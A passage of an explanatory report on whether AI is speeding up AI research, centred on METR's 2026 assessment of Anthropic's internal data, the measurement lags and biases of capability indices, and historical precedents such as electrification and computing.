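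A J-curve dip could therefore also explain why the number of experiments levelled off in the months after the shutdown. If the rebuilding held experiments back, their number should rise again once the new systems are in place, even without more chips. If computing power is the limit, the number will stay flat until OpenAI buys more chips or reduces the computing power each experiment needs.

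## Are AI models improving faster, and how late would the measures show it?

Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, and AI tools probably explain much of the change. METR reached this conclusion in November 2026, after studying the company's internal data for eleven weeks. By then the faster pace had lasted a year, and for the first several months nobody could tell whether the pace had changed or one model was unusually good. The measures may exaggerate the gain, and Anthropic has kept most of the best evidence on that question private.

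### Eleven weeks of access

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power for training, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reproduces METR's own list, which also includes measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

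METR called this access unprecedented, but its staff had to request each item, and Anthropic refused a few requests as too sensitive. The staff did not ask to try the unreleased models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

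METR defines acceleration as the ratio of two growth rates. An acceleration of 2 means that a lab now makes in one year the progress that used to take two. The answer depends on which rates one compares, and Park (2026), in *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가*, a detailed Korean summary, repeats an invented example of METR's. Some measure of progress used to double every year. It now grows ninefold a year, and without AI it would grow threefold. Because this growth multiplies, the calculation uses logarithms:

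- compared with the past: log 9 / log 2 = 3.2
- compared with the present without AI: log 9 / log 3 = 2

This lab has become 3.2 times as fast, but AI has only doubled its speed.

### From 15 points a year to 29

METR's main evidence is Anthropic's version of the capability index, on which Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year from March 2024 to October 2025 and about 29 points a year after that.

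| Analysis | New growth rate compared with the old |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main method | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. The wider range comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. The distance between one score and the next isn't fixed, so an assumption that stretches the top of the scale makes recent progress look faster. Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

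METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case the company sped up by less than 1.9 times. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor comparison. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, so the index alone is better evidence of a substantial acceleration at Anthropic than of a doubling. METR's overall judgement of about 2 times also draws on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and not everyone on the team agreed with that judgement.

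### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Labs train each generation of models with more computing power. This growth was under way before October 2025 and is part of the reason the index rose 15 points a year, so computing power could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster. METR saw Anthropic's figures for training computing power in each area and is confident that faster growth in it did not cause the acceleration.

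A single large model could still have caused a jump. Todd suggested this in early 2026, noting that Claude Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's other models and so might be about five times as large. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview. The points fit quite well if the slope also rises to 1.63 times its old value, so in this version the jump explains part of the doubling, but progress still speeds up.

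METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If that share applies to the index, AI adds about 11 of the 14 extra points a year. Without AI, the index would rise by about 18 points a year instead of 29, so AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.6.

AI's share of the speedup was smaller in late 2025, because other causes probably played a large part then and AI's contribution grew over the following months. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80 percent figure, but part of the logic is public. As ideas get harder to find, a lab needs more and more research effort to keep the same pace. To speed up, it therefore needs some input to start growing faster, and help from AI is a natural candidate. For example, code per contributor at Anthropic more than tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026.

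Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, but now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured an explanation that had nothing to do with AI, which Anthropic redacted.

### What Anthropic kept private

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but it reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included important intermediate measures, estimates of how fast methods are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this material because it could help other developers go faster.

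That reason is plausible, because competitors would want a list of what speeds up a leading lab. But the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR on the 80 percent figure. Even the hidden evidence may not be decisive, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration in the next year, but this finding is also hard to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed two conflicts of interest: one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR could lose future access to companies if it criticized the redactions.

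### How fast researchers would have to be

The 2-times estimate can be tested against what is known about researchers' output. Models improve through better methods and more training computing power. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of the improvement to methods. At 60 percent, methods supply 60 of every 100 units of progress and computing power supplies 40. If total progress doubles to 200 units while computing power still supplies 40, methods must supply 160, about 2.7 times as much as before.

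Better methods need experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally, researchers must work about seven times as fast (2.7 squared). Cotra, who makes this argument, estimates four to nine times, then raises the estimate to perhaps ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls on Slack in October, Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence.

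The calculation also works in the other direction. If researchers became about 2.8 times as fast, as Kwa estimated, Greenblatt's formula makes the search for methods 1.77 times as fast, and total progress comes to:

40 + 60 × 1.77 = 146

Progress would then be about 1.5 times as fast as before. Kwa's figure is for the second quarter of 2026, and agents have improved since, so the figure for October could well be higher. An AI contribution of 1.5 or 1.6 times still fits the evidence on researchers' output better than a doubling.

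### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company was less definite in private. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that an overall speedup above 2 seemed plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

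In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for doubled progress. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's assessment as evidence that Anthropic had already met it.

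Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of baseline. The August claim, as Benzinga (2026) describes it, compares research with what it would be without AI, while the threshold compares progress with its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. By METR's central guesses for October, the index rises 1.9 times as fast as in the past but only about 1.6 times as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic's sentence could therefore have been true, although readers would be unlikely to infer from it that one indicator stood at 1.97.

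In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) raised a related objection. It said Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and looked for full automation of research, and so had missed the possibility of a large acceleration before that point. METR still agreed that the risk from the models of the time was very low.

### Adoption and acceleration on one calendar

Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The table sets the spread of agents beside the growth of the company's index.

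| Date | Use of AI at Anthropic | Index growth |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude writes a few percent of merged code | About 15 points a year |
| October 2025 | Engineers hand over whole pieces of work | Changes to about 29 points a year |
| End of 2025 | Code per contributor 2.5 times the old level | About 29 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Code per contributor 8 times the old level | About 29 |
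| August 2026 | Claude leads 26% of research and development, up from under 1% in February | About 29 |
| October 2026 | Staff put their own speed-up at 12 times | About 29, with perhaps 80% of the increase due to AI |

The slope changed eight months after the release of Claude Code. If agents caused the change, their effect took eight months to appear, compared with decades for electric motors. But agents would have had to start helping well before October. dprkay expects a fairly long gap between a model's arrival and any visible effect on progress, because training takes time and researchers have to learn to use the new model well. For improvements in pretraining, dprkay guesses the gap is three to six months. On that guess, the agents behind the October change would be those of spring and early summer 2025, when, in METR's first trial, AI slowed experienced developers down. Those developers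 did not work at AI labs, but the trial makes early agents an unlikely main cause.

Most of the adoption also came after the change. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects that coding agents work on has more than doubled since late 2025. If AI became the main cause only during 2026, the delay was at least a year, and could have been as long as 20 months, since METR's 80 percent applies to October 2026.

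The estimated acceleration depends on the assumed date of the change. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic calculated it with the change placed at different models. Growth rose by a factor of 1.86 with the change at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and by a factor of 4.28 with the change at Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The second figure is higher mostly because very few models came after that date and one of them was Mythos Preview.

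OpenAI's history suggests another cause. After METR's assessment appeared, nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, that OpenAI's models had roughly doubled their rate of improvement on the index in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI introduced reasoning models at that time, using large amounts of reinforcement learning to train them to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were still too weak to explain the speed-up. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025. Improvement sped up once at each lab, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

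Epoch AI found that progress across the industry had sped up since 2023 on three of its four measures of capability, which fits this account. Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fit the data best, and the line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

This objection is serious because it also weakens the argument that AI must be keeping the pace up. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's progress stayed on its steeper line after 2024, so a new training method can apparently sustain a doubled pace for some time without much help from agents. METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and still gave AI most of the credit, but outsiders cannot repeat that comparison. Later data should help separate the two explanations. Late adoption of reinforcement learning would increase Anthropic's pace once, while help from ever better agents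 should increase it further, unless ideas get harder to find just as quickly.

### Why a new slope takes months to show

A faster pace becomes visible only once an index has moved clearly above its old trend. Suppose an index has been rising 15 points a year and, because scores are noisy, has to be 6 points above that trend before anyone can be confident the pace has increased. The wait in years is then 6 divided by the number of points the index gains each year beyond the usual 15.

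| New pace | Extra points a year | Time until the gap is 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% faster | 3 | 2 years |
| 50% faster | 7.5 | About 10 months |
| Twice as fast | 15 | About 5 months |
| Rising steadily to twice as fast over a year | 0 at first, 15 after a year | About 11 months |

The last row is the most realistic, since researchers adopt agents gradually. In that case, the pace has already reached 1.9 times its old level by the time the gap stands out. A small acceleration, such as 20 percent, could last longer than several generations of models without anyone being sure of it.

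In spring 2026, Todd asked whether an acceleration had begun and concluded that it was too early to tell. Mythos Preview showed about six months' progress in two months on Anthropic's index, but it was a single data point, and Anthropic might just have been catching up with OpenAI. He suggested checking whether the next one or two large models were also above the trend. By November, METR had scores for several newer models, some unreleased, and these made a lasting acceleration look more likely than a single jump.

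Outsiders see a change of pace later than the lab does because the lab uses a model before releasing it. Anthropic's chart of code per person marks internal access to Mythos Preview separately from its release, and METR dated each model by when most employees could use it for this reason. According to Mowshowitz, including the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, and someone with data on only the public models could still argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and its pace did not change. In the example, if the lab releases a model three months after it starts using it, the public sees the doubled pace after about eight months instead of five. An improvement in training methods takes even longer to show, since nobody can see its effect until the lab has trained a model with it.

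Benchmarks also become less sensitive as scores approach the maximum, so a new model may be much better than the last but score only slightly higher. By the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model that improves from 145 to 150 points on the index should raise its ARC-AGI score from 48 to 72 percent. An equal improvement from 160 to 165 should raise the score only from 96 to 98 percent, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide.

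Anthropic wrote in August that its most concrete task-based tests had begun to "saturate", which made it less confident in its own estimate. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Todd estimated about 40 hours for Mythos Preview, but the longest task in the test took 30. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Harder tests solve the problem for a while, but people have to write them and time skilled workers on them, which takes longer as the tasks get longer.

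### How the measures could exaggerate

Tuning to benchmarks would make progress look faster than it is, because training a model on tasks similar to those in the tests raises its scores more than its general ability. As with mismeasured national output, this error distorts the comparison only if it has grown. If 5 of the 29 points a year came from tuning that the lab didn't do before October 2025, the real acceleration would be from 15 to 24 points a year, or 1.6 times.

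The choice of benchmark tasks could also make AI progress appear to speed up more than it has overall, even if no lab is trying to raise its scores. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can grade, and benchmarks consist mostly of such tasks because they also rely on automatic grading. As labs moved more of their training to this method, the rate of progress could have doubled on gradable tasks while staying the same on open-ended work. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and is less certain that the acceleration extends further. It may not extend to parts of research such as choosing the next experiment, which is one of the hardest tasks to grade.

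An unusually slow start would also inflate the ratio. Anthropic was behind on the index before late 2025. If its normal pace had been 20 points a year instead of 15, then 29 points would be an acceleration of only 1.45 times, close to what METR found for all developers together.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with little real improvement, but the next tenfold rise, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, takes far more. A model that improved steadily would seem to speed up as its time horizon passed through the 2-to-30-minute range and slow down afterwards.

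### Evidence from real work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks are a poor guide to what AI can do inside a lab. He compares time horizons estimated from index scores with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own employees' use of agents. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based horizons for the same models are 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. The best model of September had an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's real figure and 177 times Google's, so the real horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes.

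He attributes the gap to selection. A benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and much real work can't be marked that way. He also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark extrapolations predicted. If real research has sped up this little, we can infer little from a doubled slope on an index about how soon AI could take over research.

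However, a horizon at 80 percent success is a very demanding measure. Some tasks people give to agents are impossible, because the data are missing or the idea is wrong. If a tenth of tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed at 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, and if a fifth are impossible, it must succeed at all the others. Benchmarks leave out most such tasks, so part of the gap would exist even for a perfect agent. People also tend to hand over harder work as agents improve, which holds down the success rate. In October, OpenAI's agents still completed about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, so "12 minutes" is a misleading summary of what they can do.

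The level of a time horizon is also much less certain than its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. Plausible errors moved the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, but their doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. If benchmarks overstated real ability by a constant factor of 33, they would still measure its growth rate correctly. This does not answer Naam's claim that the gap is widening, but that claim covers only a few months, during which OpenAI also shut down and rebuilt part of its research systems.

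Naam uses almost no data from Anthropic, so his evidence does little to confirm or refute METR's main finding. He blames the company for this and calls its redactions irresponsible. His evidence is still a good reason not to extend METR's result from well-specified tasks to research as a whole. Anthropic could test whether the result extends that far by giving each new model the same sample of real research tasks, including the messy ones.

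## Do the precedents carry over to AI labs?

Most of the causes that delayed productivity gains from electric motors and computers are weak or missing in an AI lab, which has no old factory to replace and makes the tool it uses. For work that agents can already do, the remaining causes imply delays of months rather than decades. The precedents are a better guide to bottlenecks than to delays, and the most likely bottleneck in a lab is running experiments, because chips are scarce.

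### Five causes of delay

| Cause | Factories and offices | AI labs | Delay for a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived plant | Owners kept mills designed around shafts for decades | Agents run on the chips a lab already has, but new methods wait for the next training run | Months, or a year or more if the lab needs new data centres |
| Slow spread across firms | Thousands of owners adopted at different times | One company can give all its researchers access at once | None |
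| Scarce skills | Engineers and workers had to learn about electric power | Researchers know the models but are new to supervising agents | Months |
| Immature or costly tool | Good steam engines and cheap current took decades to arrive | Agents write code well but choose experiments poorly | None for most coding, perhaps years for research judgement |
| Separate makers and users | Factory owners waited for toolmakers | The lab trains its own agents | None, except for chips and electricity |

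The delays in the last column are rough judgements. They also overlap, since researchers can learn to supervise agents while they wait for a training run.

Mill owners kept their old buildings because they had already paid for them. Agents do not make a lab's expensive chips obsolete, because the same chips can run agents, experiments or training. The closest equivalent to an old mill is a training run in progress. If a lab starts a four-month run in January and an agent finds a better way to train in February, the new method may have to wait until May. The wait is longer if faster researchers need more chips than the lab has, since a new data centre usually takes a year or more to build.

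Each earlier technology needed a different kind of reorganisation, according to the IMF (2025). Steam moved workers into factories, electrification changed production lines, and information technology changed how firms ran their administration. Reorganising a lab around AI is most like the change for information technology, because it alters procedures rather than buildings. But computers took five to seven years to have their largest measured effect on firms, so having no old buildings to replace does not by itself make a short delay likely.

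Companies that were digital from the start are a closer precedent. Baily and colleagues cite Timothy Bresnahan's observation that machine learning spread first in such companies because they had to change little else. They could replace older software with it or use it for work they had not done before. Amazon was using machine learning to forecast demand in 2009 and Google to rank search results in 2011, but it began to catch on at other firms only around 2018. An AI lab is more like Amazon than like those other firms. However, the internet companies began with the uses that needed the least reorganisation, so their example is a poor guide to how long deeper changes take.

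The historical delays are also averages over a whole country. Suppose 30 equal firms adopt a technology, one each year, and each produces 20 percent more from two years after it adopts. In year 10, only eight firms are producing more, and total output is up by 5.3 percent. Total output isn't up by the full 20 percent until year 32, although no firm waited more than two years after adopting. A lab is like one of these firms, so only the two-year wait applies to it.

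People inside a company may also be slow to use the tools they have. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of free users and 7 percent of paying users used them on a given day, according to O'Reilly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use such figures to argue that "deployment is not diffusion". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that access matters less than how many people use a tool, for how long and for what. By that standard, diffusion is well advanced at OpenAI, where most researchers run several agents at once.

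Supervising agents takes practice. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, output was still rising nine months after developers started using AI, though better models were part of the reason. Learning to choose good experiments takes much longer, and a lab cannot quickly hire many more people who do it well.

The cost of AI is falling much faster than the cost of electricity did. According to Baily and colleagues, the price of computing power on a mid-priced Nvidia graphics chip fell 58-fold between 2007 and 2024, from $1,163 to $20 per trillion operations a second. The price of electricity fell about 7 percent a year in the first half of the twentieth century, or 3.4-fold over 17 years. Better algorithms also halved the cost of training about every eight months until 2024.

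The ability of AI agents is harder to predict than their cost. In early 2025 Joeran Beel and two colleagues tested the AI Scientist, Sakana's research agent, and five of its twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. Agents now write code far more reliably, but OpenAI's researchers still criticise their research judgement. Steam engines took about a century to reach their potential, and nobody knows how many more generations of models it will take for agents to develop good research judgement.

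Factory owners had to wait for toolmakers, but a lab that finds its agents misreading training logs can train the next model to read them correctly. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, describes four steps in the spread of AI: invention, products, adoption, and changes to organisations and laws. Earlier steps need feedback from later ones, which can take a long time. The essay gives the example of Waymo, whose self-driving cars date back about 20 years. When the product is a research agent, a lab can take all four steps itself and get the feedback within days. The lab still needs outsiders to find out how well its models do other work, such as medicine or law.

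### A tool that keeps changing

Electric motors changed little in the time it took to rebuild a factory, but AI tools can change while researchers are still adapting to them. Anthropic describes ways of working that range from copying a chatbot's code to handing whole files to agents, and none of them lasted more than about two years.

When AI models improve quickly, reorganising work around them can take more time than it saves. Suppose a team spends four weeks building a workflow that saves it one day in every five. The team needs to use the workflow for 20 weeks to recover that time. If a new model makes the workflow useless after 16 weeks, the team has saved only 3.2 weeks, a net loss of 0.8 weeks. It would have done better to keep its old methods and wait for the new model. Rapid improvement can therefore itself cause delay, because each expected release is a reason to put off reorganising.

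The risk depends on what the team builds. Instructions that work around one model's mistakes lose their value when the next model stops making them. Automated tests, clean data and experiment tracking remain useful, and may become more valuable as agents get better at using them. A lab that concentrates on these can keep most of its investment from one model to the next.

A lab can also avoid some of the reorganisation by changing the tool. The workers at MacroMed had to give up their old habits because they could not alter the machines. An AI lab can record how its researchers work and train a model to suit their habits. This takes months, but the lab was going to train a new model anyway, and every researcher gets the improvement at once.

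### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope?

Factory owners could not directly use a motor to invent a better one. Baily and colleagues ask whether generative AI is more like a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope, and the answer affects how long its gains could last.

Light bulbs made workplaces brighter and safer. Productivity rose as they spread, but once every workplace had them, growth returned to its old rate. The dynamo, a general-purpose technology, led to a series of further inventions, and their temporary boosts to growth overlapped. The compound microscope belongs to a different category, inventions of methods of invention, which make research itself more efficient. The idea goes back to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, and in 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches gave the example of hybrid corn, which was a way of breeding new varieties rather than a single better plant.

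Baily and colleagues sort these inventions by how they help research.

| Type of help | Examples |
|---|---|
| Observation | Telescope, compound microscope, DNA sequencer |
| Analysis | Mainframe, personal computer, machine learning |
| Communication | Printing press, internet protocol |
| Organisation | Scientific societies, corporate laboratories |

They conclude that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and an invention of a method of invention, because it can help in all four ways. It can fill in missing parts of images, find patterns in text, draft papers, and simulate experiments that would otherwise need a laboratory.

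Their evidence is mostly about the use of AI. Scientists make up 0.9 percent of American employment but accounted for 6.4 percent of the requests to Claude that they examined. Only 0.9 percent of all requests involved tasks directly related to scientific discovery. Early versions of their paper cited a study in which AI greatly sped up the discovery of new materials, but the author's institution later questioned whether the study was genuine. Baily and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field still needed credible evidence on research efficiency. METR's assessment of Anthropic now provides some evidence for AI research, though not for other sciences.

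They also write that inventions of this kind raise productivity growth for a sustained period. This is too optimistic if ideas keep getting harder to find, because the effect of a one-time gain on growth then fades. Growth stays higher only if the microscope itself keeps improving.

AI agents keep improving, and they help to improve themselves. Computer chips are a partial precedent, because engineers have long designed new chips with software that runs on older ones. Chips became much cheaper, but the rate of improvement did not keep rising, and Baily and colleagues see signs that it has slowed since transistors became harder to shrink. Using a tool to make its successor is therefore not enough for runaway progress. The precedent is weaker if agents take over most of the research, since design software only ever did part of the work.

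### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will change the economy as deeply as electricity did, but over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, Narayanan divides the process into methods, products, early adoption and adaptation, each with its own speed limits. He and Kapoor write in their guide that the effects will be gradual even if AI capabilities advance quickly, because organisations and laws are slow to change. American air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of not replacing it.

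Their argument about bottlenecks matters most for labs. They repeatedly find that AI speeds up steps that were not bottlenecks, because earlier technologies had already made those steps efficient. Regulation and other outside constraints still slow the other steps. They add that in scientific research, competition can turn higher productivity into an arms race that brings society little benefit. Labs that use agents to rediscover each other's secret methods would be an example.

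They apply the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. They think it would not lead to superintelligence, because a better design cannot remove the external bottlenecks to building and using powerful AI.

A lab, however, does not have to wait for hospitals or courts to adopt its agents before using them to help build the next model. Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that building a model has external bottlenecks too, because chips, electricity and feedback from real users come from outside the research team. This is a good argument against unlimited acceleration, but a weaker one against a doubling or tripling of the pace, which might need no more chips than a lab already plans to buy.

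They acknowledge in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. In 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to it. That view is now hard to defend, although METR's estimate of a doubled pace does not show that recursive self-improvement has arrived, because people still direct the research at Anthropic.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum post, criticises their logic. It accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this doesn't put AI in the same class as past technologies, since a slow transformation can still be unlike any before it. This is correct, but it also weakens the optimistic use of history. If AI is unlike past technologies, the late success of electric motors is no reason to expect the same of AI agents.

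### Forethought on rapid feedback

Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, take the possibility of rapid feedback much more seriously. Better agents find better training methods, which produce better agents, and this cycle could in principle run on the chips a lab already owns, without the rest of the economy having to change first.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the main objection in numbers. It treats research as a combination of cognitive labour and computing power, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83. If the two inputs start with equal weight and computing power stays fixed, multiplying labour by L changes the pace of progress by a factor of:

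(0.5 × L^(−0.2) + 0.5)^(−5)

| Cognitive labour | Pace of progress |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 times |
| 10 times | 2.8 times |
| 100 times | 6 times |
| 1,000 times | 10 times |
| Unlimited | About 30 times |

Even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could not make progress more than about 30 times as fast. That limit is far above anything labs have achieved, but a lab could face diminishing returns long before reaching it, since going from 10 to 100 times as much labour only doubles the pace. The objection is therefore stronger against progress that keeps accelerating than against a large one-time increase.

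Defenders of rapid feedback can reply that good researchers need fewer chips because they can run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and write more efficient code. But Epoch AI points out that some innovations depend on scale, so a lab may be unable to improve its methods quickly without also training larger models. It considers the evidence for this bottleneck shaky and thinks automated researchers might find a way around it. The net effect is unclear, because Epoch AI also notes that some earlier analyses underestimated how fast software was improving, and correcting this makes an explosion of progress look more likely.

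Data could also be a bottleneck. In a separate article, Forethought considers the objection that training AI to do every job would require millions of examples of each, which could take years or decades to collect. Its author looked for a data bottleneck strong enough to stop progress from accelerating and ended up sceptical that one exists. The objection is weakest for AI research, because a lab's own staff and agents produce examples of it every day.

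People who work closely with these models disagree too. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) says he reluctantly believes that AI will take over AI research from end to end. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he sees more than outsiders do but also has a stake in the answer. *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that self-improvement is real and that AI tools are rapidly changing engineering and research jobs, but argues that friction will prevent a fast takeoff.

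Forecasters often study this feedback by dividing AI research into many tasks and predicting when AI will take over each. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two earlier models of this kind, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE. Dividing research into tasks represents bottlenecks well, but it represents implementation lags only if the forecaster also allows time for researchers to reorganise once AI can do a task.

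Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case about the economy as a whole, where almost every historical cause of delay still applies. Inside a lab, few of those causes are strong enough to prevent rapid feedback from starting. How far the feedback could go depends mainly on how well research labour can replace computing power, and the estimates by Whitfill and Wu were too uncertain to settle that question.

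### The famous cases all paid off

Steam, electricity and computers are famous because they eventually raised productivity. Suppose that ten promising technologies show no gain after ten years, and three of them raise productivity later. A historian who studies only those three will find that a gain always followed the delay, when it did so in only three cases out of ten. The real rate is unknown because nobody has a complete list of promising technologies.

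Predictions made before the outcome was known are a fairer sample. In 1949, when only a handful of computers existed, Edmund Berkeley predicted what they would do. According to Baily and colleagues, his list included automatic typists, translators and address books, weather forecasting, and weather control. Most of these arrived, some very late, but weather control has not. He also foresaw machines that read handwriting, which the US Post Office put to significant practical use about 50 years later. Even with a very successful technology, some of the expected gains came late and others never came.

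The choice of cases also affects what people expect after the payoff. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) thinks electrification is a good example, but that commentators should give equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War and the computer boom. The postwar boom happened without any radical new technology, so a boom doesn't prove that a new technology caused it. The computer boom ended after only about ten years. A lab that expects its agents to follow the path of electric motors should therefore also consider that any gain might be short-lived or come from something other than the agents.

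How long it is reasonable to wait for a missing gain depends on the longest plausible delay. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the gain is late and a 40 percent chance that it will never come. If it is late, it is equally likely to arrive in any year up to that longest delay. The table shows how confident this person should still be that the gain is coming.

| Years without a gain | Limit of 3 years | Limit of 30 years |
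|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 59% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 0% | 57% |

If a new technology is allowed 30 years to show results, three disappointing years hardly matter. That was reasonable for electric motors because factories lasted for decades, but most causes of delay in an AI lab last for months, so three disappointing years there would matter.

### Telling a late gain from an absent one

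Anthropic has probably already seen some productivity gain from AI tools. It is still unclear whether the precedents carry over to labs that show no acceleration, or to open-ended research at any lab. Several observations would help answer this question.

| Observation | If the gain is late | If the gain is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Proven methods waiting for the next training run | Many, and the number is growing | Few |
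| Teams that reorganised early | They get ahead of teams with the same agents | They do no better |
| An old model in a new workflow | It achieves more than it did before | It achieves about the same |
| Researchers finish building tools and return to research | Progress rises above its old rate | Progress only returns to its old rate |

For the first row, the lab should count only methods that have worked in experiments. Anthropic's staff have more ideas than they can pursue, but untested ideas indicate a bottleneck in testing, and most of them may be bad. The comparison between teams needs random assignment, because otherwise the best teams may reorganise first. Testing an old model in a new workflow separates the benefit of reorganisation from that of a better model, which the studies of software firms could not do.

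A lab could test for a shortage of chips by giving randomly chosen teams 50 percent more computing power for two months. If those teams produce many more useful results, chips were holding them back, and waiting for people to reorganise would not help much. If their output stays about the same, the lab should look at how people choose experiments or review results.

Slower growth in the computing power used for training would be another test. If models kept improving at the same rate, something else, possibly agents, would have to make up the difference. If progress slowed in proportion, agents would probably be adding little.

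A lab could also take agents away from some teams for two weeks and see how much less they achieve. This would measure how much agents already help, but not any gains still to come. It might also be hard to arrange, since many of the developers METR approached did not want to work without AI.

### Why a flat trend could still turn upwards

An index could keep rising at its old rate for years and then jump. Suppose agents take over another 10 percent of a researcher's original work each year and do it instantly, while the rest takes as long as before.

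| Year | Original work left | Researcher's speed | Gain in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.1 times | 11% |
| 3 | 70% | 1.4 times | 14% |
| 5 | 50% | 2 times | 20% |
| 7 | 30% | 3.3 times | 33% |
| 9 | 10% | 10 times | 100% |

Agents advance at the same pace every year, but most of the gain comes at the end because each step removes a larger share of the remaining work. The early gains would be hard to detect. By Greenblatt's formula, if computing power stays fixed, researchers who work 1.4 times as fast speed up the search for better methods by only about 22 percent, and that increase could take two years or more to show up in a noisy index. The late gains would also be smaller than those in the table, since researchers who work ten times as fast make the search only about 3.5 times as fast.

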